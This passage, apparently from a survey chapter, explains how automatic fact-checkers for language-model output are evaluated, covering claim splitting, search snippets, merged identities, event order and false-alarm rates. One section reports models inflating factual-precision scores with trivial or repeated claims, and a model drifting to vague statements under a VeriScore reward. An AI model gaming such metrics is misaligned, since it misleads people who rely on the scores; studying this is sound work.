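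Zhao and colleagues used a better standard: the majority verdict of three students who judged 786 claims from biographies with full access to the web. SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84% of claims and FActScore on 70%. FActScore did worse mainly because it compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page and so misses support on other pages.

The students disagreed on 101 of the claims. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of these and attributed only 24% to an annotator's mistake. Most of the others involved ambiguous wording or different levels of strictness. For example, one claim credited Ramesses III with establishing the stability of Egypt, and the students differed on whether it was enough that articles say he defended Egypt against external threats. Some of the disagreement between a checker and the human labels therefore comes from claims that people disagree on themselves.

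Even experts make many mistakes when they check claims in their own fields. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the rest, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors.

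The specialists did much better when an AI agent challenged their verdicts. When the agent disagreed with a label, it submitted evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. The specialists were evidently better at weighing evidence that someone else had found than at finding it themselves. This also means that when the human labels are fixed in advance, a checker's correct verdict can be scored as an error.

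### Search snippets and full documents

SAFE reads only search snippets, so it can miss evidence on the full page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs, but SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets mostly listed his date of birth and screen work.

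SAFE also rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. The search snippets listed the film's 50 nominations across all awards beside the words "Academy Awards, USA", and SAFE counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations. Further searches did not help because they returned much the same text. Zhao and colleagues' checker, which starts with Wikipedia, got both cases right.

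Checkers that open whole documents do better than SAFE. Fan and colleagues' checker for HalluHard agreed with people on 87.9% of verdicts about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Huang and colleagues' checker reads the entire report for context, searches for documents and summarises each one, then queries each document for details the summary left out. On their research reports it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Part of that lead could come from the labels, because an agent that persuades the auditor to change a label is later scored against the changed label.

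Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The models scored lower when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer source or in several sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. An average over all claims hides this weakness, which matters because the reader usually wants the direct answer.

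### Splitting and padding

The score also depends on how the checker splits an answer into claims. In the sentence "She was born at Windsor Castle in 1516 and married Philip of Spain at Winchester Cathedral in 1554", only Windsor is wrong. The same sentence can score anything from 0% to 80%.

| How the checker splits the sentence | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate claim for each detail | 5 | 4 | 80% |
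| One claim for the birth and one for the wedding | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| No split | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The best claim size depends on the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work in which training the splitter to suit a particular checker improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. Checkers can also accept larger claims too easily. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the splitter leaves a compound claim whole and the checker accepts it on evidence for only part of it. For example, a checker might accept a claim that includes both 1516 and Windsor when the page it consults confirms only the year.

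Factual precision is based on counting claims, so a model can raise its score by stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained two models to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts. One might say that a footballer is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league. One of the models was GPT-2, released in 2019, which stores very little information about most people. The table gives factual precision with and without the researchers' proposed correction.

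| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore, corrected | SAFE | SAFE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | under 1% | 70.3% | under 1% |

Without the correction, GPT-2's empty biographies scored higher than Mistral's ordinary ones on both checkers. Training a model on either score would therefore reward empty writing. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore as a reward, their model drifted towards vague statements, a milder form of the same problem.

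The correction, called Core, selects claims after the splitting step and before the checking step. It gives each claim *c* the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where *H* is a set of statements that are true of almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from *H* has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, while a claim with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, and only these count towards precision.

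Ten of the twelve claims about Mary I, or 83%, are supported when checked against the web. Adding ten statements such as "Mary was a person" would raise the score to 20 out of 22, or 91%. Core should discard these additions and bring the score back to about 83%.

Core depends on other language models to estimate the probabilities and to decide which claims imply others. On medical questions, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may have contained many obvious claims, or Core may have discarded useful ones.

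### True claims that give a false account

Checking claims one at a time can miss a falsehood that lies in their combination. Consider this paragraph, written as an illustration:

> Mary Tudor was a daughter of Henry VIII. She married Louis XII of France. She died in 1558.

Each sentence is true of one of two women called Mary Tudor. Mary I was Henry's daughter and died in 1558, while the Mary Tudor who married Louis was Henry's sister. A checker that searches for each claim about "Mary Tudor" separately can find support for all three and score the paragraph 100%, even though no one woman fits all three claims.

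*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) found that models can combine facts about different people who share a name. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave models retrieved passages from which to write a biography for each name. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. FActScore gave the biography 100%, even though the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football.

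Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. If it chose the page for Mary I, the paragraph above would score two out of three. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
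|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore because it copied sentences from the passages well but had trouble distinguishing the people they described. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators, but it gave Llama 86.4%, so it missed about half of the drop from FActScore. Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names and tested models from 2023, so their figures do not measure how often current models merge people in ordinary use.

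Checking claims separately also leaves the links between them untested, as with Chuck Norris's karate title and his reputation, so a misleading order of events can get through. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. In the paper's example, a man named Mike is violent before his girlfriend Amy leaves him and goes out with someone else. The altered version puts her outing first, so she seems to have provoked his violence.

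FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 at telling true summaries from altered ones, which is no better than guessing. The best of the existing methods was to have GPT-4o-mini compare the whole text with the source, and it reached only 0.64. Zheng and colleagues then built a checker, DoveScore, that takes order into account:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here *S<sub>E</sub>* is the share of events that the source supports, and *S<sub>D</sub>* is the same share for descriptive facts. *S<sub>O</sub>* is the share of pairs of supported events that appear in the right order, and α is the share of claims that describe events.

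DoveScore reached 0.65, barely better than comparing the whole texts. One reason may be that all pairs count equally. Ten events form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses only one pair, which lowers *S<sub>O</sub>* from 1 to 0.98. The penalty is the same whether the swap is harmless or exchanges a cause with its effect. These tests used fairly small models, and stronger ones may detect more.

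### When most of the flags are wrong

A checker with a modest error rate can still flag more true claims than false ones. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of claims, whether they are true or false, and that 5% of a model's claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 |
| Passed | 5 | 855 |

Of the 140 flags, 95 (68%) are on true claims. Deleting everything flagged would cut the share of false claims from 5% to 0.6%, at the cost of a tenth of the true ones. More generally, if the checker's error rate is *e* and the share of false claims is *q*, most flags are wrong when

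$$e(1-q) > (1-e)\,q$$

which simplifies to *e* > *q*. As models make fewer errors, checkers therefore have to improve just as quickly to keep most of their flags correct.

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a small checker of the same name, with four billion parameters. It reads a document and a claim, then gives a verdict and a justification that cites the relevant parts of the document. On claims from RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on given documents, it was right about 90% of the time. It caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, but it also flagged 1,396 of the 15,045 supported ones, so about 59% of its flags were wrong.

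To train HalluGuard, the researchers had a larger model write one claim for each of about 86,000 web documents, with half of the claims supported. Two models of very different sizes then judged each claim and explained their judgments. After removing doubtful examples, the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the responses from the larger of these two models.

The citations partly address the problem of false alarms, because a person can check the cited passage and overrule the verdict. GPT-4o rated HalluGuard's justifications about as highly as those of Qwen3-32B, the larger model it learned from. Nobody measured whether the justifications help people spot false alarms.

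HalluGuard scores 75.7% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven sets of claims with human labels, and GPT-4o scores 75.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so guessing would give 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best score was about 79.5% by November 2026. Results vary greatly between the sets. Hobbs and Hinson's system scores 90.6% on one but 60.0% on ExpertQA, where none of the leading systems does much better.

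GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company Genstrata developed, combines three models. Two of them, used alone, accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. To reduce false alarms, GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with the strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

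Agreement between models was most useful for identifying supported claims. When the two cheaper models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. Only a fifth of the claims met this condition, but a person reviewing an answer could reasonably skip those.

Combining checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured how often checkers' errors coincide, on a scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always). A Qwen model and a Gemma model, which come from different companies, scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

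### Comparing two systems with the same checker

A checker that is unreliable on single claims can still show which of two systems is better. If it flags a share *s* of the unsupported claims and a share *f* of the supported ones, a system with a true rate *q* of unsupported claims will have a measured rate of

$$m = s\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 10%, a checker would measure 14.0% unsupported claims for a system whose true rate is 5%, and 11.6% for one whose true rate is 2%. Both figures are far too high and make the better system look only slightly better, but they rank the systems correctly. Similarly, Mulakkayala and colleagues' three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order but gave widely different rates.

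Researchers can test whether a checker ranks answers in the right order by planting errors in them, which avoids labelling every claim by hand. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added progressively more errors to answers and compared the scores. Scores from language models asked to judge the answers tracked the increase in errors less reliably than scores from a more explicit method.

The order can also be wrong if the checker's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose the better system writes about more obscure subjects, and the checker wrongly flags 14% of its supported claims. Its measured rate of unsupported claims rises to 15.5%, and it now looks worse than the system with 5% unsupported claims. FActScore made this kind of mistake when it ranked Llama above Tulu. Anyone comparing two systems should check a sample of claims from each by hand to see whether the checker's error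 rates are similar for both.
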